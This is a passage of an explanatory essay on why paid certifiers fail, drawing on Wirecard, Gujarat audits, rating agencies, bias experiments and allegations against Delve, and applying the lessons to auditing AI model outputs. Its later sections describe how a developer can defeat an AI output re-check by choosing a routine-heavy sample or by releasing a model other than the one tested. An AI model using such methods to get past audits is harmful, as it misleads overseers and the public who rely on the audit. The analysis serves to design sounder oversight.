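| EY at Wirecard | Wirecard | That a trustee held the cash | About 5 years | The *Financial Times*, KPMG and two banks | €500,000, some large clients and the right to take new listed ones for two years |
| Ordinary pollution audits in Gujarat | The plant | Little, as some auditors probably invented readings | Years, though the regulator had suspicions | Researchers' back-checks | Nothing |
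| New York bias audits | Employer or software vendor | The choice of data | Up to 2½ years (possible errors) | Academics and the State Comptroller | Nothing known |
| Arena's leaderboard | Nobody hires Arena to rank models, but developers buy its other services | That the tested model was the released one | Days (Llama 4) | Outside users | Nothing known |

Clients chose and paid the certifier in most of these cases, but that alone does not prove being paid by clients caused the errors. The cases are well known because they went wrong, and companies also choose and pay the auditors for thousands of audits that nobody has had reason to doubt. Only the Gujarat experiment had a comparison group. The SEC found that Egan-Jones, which earned most of its money from investors, raised a rating after a client complained, so changing who pays does not remove pressure from clients.

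Certifiers could easily have checked most of what they took on trust. One question to Barclays about Chewco, or to OCBC about the escrow accounts, might have exposed the problem. The rating agencies could not have checked every borrower, but they could have learned a lot from a small sample. If one borrower in ten had overstated his income, checking 50 at random would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one false statement.

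People outside the certifier usually raised the alarm first. Several, such as Wirecard's short-sellers and the Cohere researchers who criticised Arena, had something to gain.

Andersen collapsed and the rating agencies survived, although the agencies' errors cost investors far more. Andersen's clients could move to four other large audit firms, but every large rating agency had made the same mistake, so bond issuers had no better one to choose. The fear of losing its reputation has little effect on a certifier when the whole industry has relied on the same bad assumption.

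### Four causes of a false certificate

A certifier may knowingly sign a false statement to keep the fee, or it may have persuaded itself that the statement is true. It may also lack the skill to tell, or complete every step on its checklist without discovering the error. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Heavier penalties can deter auditors who know they are lying, but not those who believe what they sign. Paying Moody's from a public fund would not have given it the skill to estimate the correlation between mortgage defaults.

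Gujarat offers the clearest evidence of deliberate falsehood, because unconscious bias can't explain recording a reading that was never taken. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of corrupting incentives in other fields. Financial auditors did worse work for clients that seemed willing to buy other services later. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also offered those executives other services. But a study of takeovers found that the chance to sell more services did not lower the quality of independent experts' reports.

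A certifier that lacks skill can mislead the public even when it has no client to please. Raji and colleagues give the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory that tests face-recognition software. Until outside researchers raised the question, the laboratory did not compare error rates between demographic groups, so for years it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

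### Experiments on unconscious bias

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on the question.

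The first study tested 139 auditors who had recently moved from Andersen to one of the four largest audit firms. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a loss-making football team and recorded a $212 million asset from the purchase. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

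The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. Any difference is surprising because the cases were hypothetical, so no fee depended on the answers. The auditors had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had just seen their old firm destroyed.

The second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they have a reason to. The 112 volunteers were in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. Everyone read the same information about an invented company. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave the researchers a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if that valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight accounting and finance professors.

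The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

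In the second experiment, each adviser received a flat $9, a share in the result or the prospect of more work from the client. The type of pay had no significant effect on their private valuations, though with about 19 advisers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Even advisers on a flat fee favoured the side they worked for, so Gujarat's flat fee might have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors.

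Real audits differ from these tasks in ways that could make the bias smaller. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud. Auditors can also collect more evidence instead of judging from a short description, and their colleagues review their work. The volunteers first advised one side, which an auditor is not supposed to do, and some may have repeated their first figure in private to be consistent. Other differences could make the bias larger, since real auditors work with the same managers for years and have far more than $9 at stake. The experiments make it plausible that Andersen's partners believed their own reasoning about Enron, but they cannot show how often auditors deceive themselves.

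### Procedure in place of checking

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described another way audits can fail. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot easily judge how well a hospital treats its patients, so they check whether it has a system for monitoring treatment and whether staff have filled in the forms. The hospital learns to produce good forms, and the audit result reassures ministers and patients although it may reveal little about the treatment. Outsiders rarely learn how good an audit was, and Power argued that governments tend to respond to failed audits by ordering more of them.

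EY's memo on Wirecard's partner business, which ten accountants wrote or approved, partly fits this description. Illinois's audits, which check AI developers against their own frameworks, could come to fit it too.

A fixed procedure can work well if it produces evidence that the client does not control, as bank confirmations and Gujarat's back-checks do.

### Price competition and the allegations against Delve

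Large companies often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security measures. The supplier wants the report quickly and cheaply, and its customer may want little more than a copy on file. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), accountants warned that the push for high-volume work could reduce the reports' quality and objectivity.

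The next month, an anonymous group of clients accused Delve, a San Francisco start-up whose software prepares companies for these audits, of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, examined 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. In 259 reports, the auditor was supposed to have tested the client's security measures over about three months. DeepDelver alleges that all 259 had identical tests and conclusions, and that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems.

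One of those conclusions was that no customer had left the company during the period. If each of the 259 companies had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in that time, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be less than one in 500,000 (0.95²⁵⁹).

According to DeepDelver, Delve first offered a price of $15,000. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing (attempts to break into the client's systems). Even if everything else had been free, that would have paid only $30 an hour for the testing. The client was also partly to blame, because it adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate when it lacked the time to rewrite them.

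Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the security measures and issue the final reports. It argues that reports overlap because clients adopt standard sets of measures, and that Delve's pre-filled documents are only starting points. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik later apologised to customers for falling short of the company's own standards. He offered free repeat audits and announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the data. According to The Tech (2026), the founders denied in a video on April 3 that the source was a whistleblower.

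How DeepDelver got the documents does not settle whether its claims about them are true. Standard sets of measures would explain why the reports list the same measures, but not why hundreds of tests would produce the same results with the same word missing. But draft reports cannot prove that no auditor did any testing. DeepDelver says the final reports it compared with their drafts had the same text, but this could also happen if an auditor tested everything and found nothing to change. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

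The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. It warned peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work, about audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such audits break professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The article adds that where the risk seems high, reviewers may compare several reports, often about five. Comparing reports can reveal copying that a reviewer might miss by reading only one.

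If the allegations are true, Delve resembles BF Borgers, the Colorado audit firm that also had many small clients to lose. Delve had more than 1,700 customers, but they may all have wanted the same quick, cheap report, and a stricter competitor would have lost them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may also bear the legal risk, which would give the issuers less to fear.

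### What carries over to AI outputs

Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields including finance, nursing homes and children's toys. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information. Wherever the assessed party chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor also needed accreditation. AI audits often lack both the access and the accreditation. New York does not approve the auditors of hiring software. In a voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells such software, the auditor reviewed the documents for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

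The evidence for remedies from other fields varies in strength. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect, who were mostly foreign. The two groups worked in different countries, so inspections may not explain the whole difference. The evidence for making auditors rotate is mixed, because a new auditor brings a new perspective but knows less about the company.

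AI outputs are easier to recheck than bond ratings or waste water samples, because a developer can keep every answer its model gives and a second team can check exactly the same material the next day. A bond may take years to default, and waste water changes between the audit and the back-check.

Suppose an auditor reports that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain errors, when the true figure is 6%. If a second team re-checks 200 random answers, it should find errors in about 12, whereas the auditor's figure implies four. The chance that the team finds four or fewer is about 0.6%.

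The team should not accuse the auditor after finding only five errors, because a sample of 200 will contain five or more 37% of the time even if the 2% error rate is correct. If officials investigate only when the team finds nine or more, they will wrongly suspect an accurate auditor about 2% of the time and still catch the false report about 85% of the time.

Re-checking a few hundred answers works for common errors but not for rare disasters. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 200 will almost certainly contain none. Finding no failures in 200 answers gives reasonable confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. An auditor who vouches that a model will not cause a catastrophe is therefore in much the same position as an agency that rates a bond AAA.

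### When a re-check fails

The re-checkers need to be able to recognise errors. If they notice only one in three, they will find about four in the 200 answers and seem to confirm the auditor's 2% error rate. Checking a translation takes someone who knows both languages, and checking a legal answer may take a lawyer an hour. Officials who buy the cheapest re-check are likely to get one that misses many errors.

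Re-checking is more deceptive when the re-checkers miss the same errors as the auditor. Suppose both examine the 200 answers and each finds four of the 12 errors. If they miss errors independently, their lists will usually have only one or two in common, and anyone who compares the lists can tell that both missed many. But if they had the same training, or used the same AI model to help them, they may find the same four, and their agreement will look reassuring even though both missed the other eight. Re-checking 20,000 answers would not help, because the estimated error rate would be more precise but still too low.

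The three rating agencies had a similar problem when they agreed about subprime mortgages. Adding known errors to the sample can show how many of them the re-checkers catch, but only for kinds of error somebody has thought of.

The developer can also defeat a re-check by choosing the sample. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers are to routine questions, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are to difficult ones, with an error rate of 26%. The overall error rate is 6%. If the developer hands over 200 routine answers, even perfect re-checkers will find only about two errors, and the auditor's 2% will look too harsh. To prevent this, somebody independent has to draw the sample at random from the complete record, including answers from the version the public uses, which may differ from the tested version, as it did with Meta's Llama 4.

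### What a layperson could have seen

The public could not have repeated the certifiers' work, but in some cases could have seen signs of trouble. AAA-rated CDOs paid more interest than AAA-rated corporate bonds, which suggested that investors did not consider them equally safe. The *Financial Times* published its first doubts about Wirecard five years before the company collapsed. Delve's clients had public "trust pages" describing their security. Oliver reports in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* DeepDelver's claim that 321 of 322 such pages listed identical sets of measures. If so, anyone who compared two of them could have become suspicious.

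In other cases the public had almost no evidence to judge by. People could not see Andersen's warnings to Enron's directors, Gujarat's audit reports or developers' private tests on Arena, and the lack of a bias audit on a New York employer's website does not show whether the employer broke the law.

For a layperson facing Goldman's question of whom to believe, the best clue is probably criticism from people the client does not pay, but critics are often wrong. Suppose one listed company in 100 is a fraud, and newspapers publish detailed doubts about half of the frauds and 1% of the honest companies. Among 10,000 companies, they would doubt 50 frauds and 99 honest companies, so only about a third of the doubted companies would be frauds. Such doubts are far too weak to convict anyone, but they give a small investor good reason to buy something else, a choice that job applicants and people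 who live downstream of a factory usually lack.
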